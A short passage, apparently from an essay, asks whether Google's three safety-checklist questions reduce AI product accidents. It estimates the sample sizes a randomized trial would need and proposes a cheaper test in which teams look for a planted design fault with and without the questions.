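No published study seems to have measured whether Google's three questions reduce accidents. The research on surgery, conference papers and company practice doesn't, and the surgical results can't substitute for such a study because surgeons were checking that they had carried out steps already known to help, such as giving antibiotics on time. For many of the problems Google's questions cover, engineers don't yet have an equally dependable step to check.

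A direct trial would be difficult because serious accidents are fairly rare. Suppose that 5% of AI products cause a serious accident in their first year, and that using the checklist questions would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 900 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies would also agree to have the way they check their products assigned at random.

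Testing whether the questions help teams find faults would be much easier. Researchers could give every team the same design with a planted fault, such as a crash penalty that is too small, and give the questions to only half the teams. If 40% of teams would find the fault without the questions and 60% with them, about 95 teams in each group would be enough. A third group could receive specific items, like the one for the robot's arm, to show how much of any benefit comes from the three questions and how much from making them specific.
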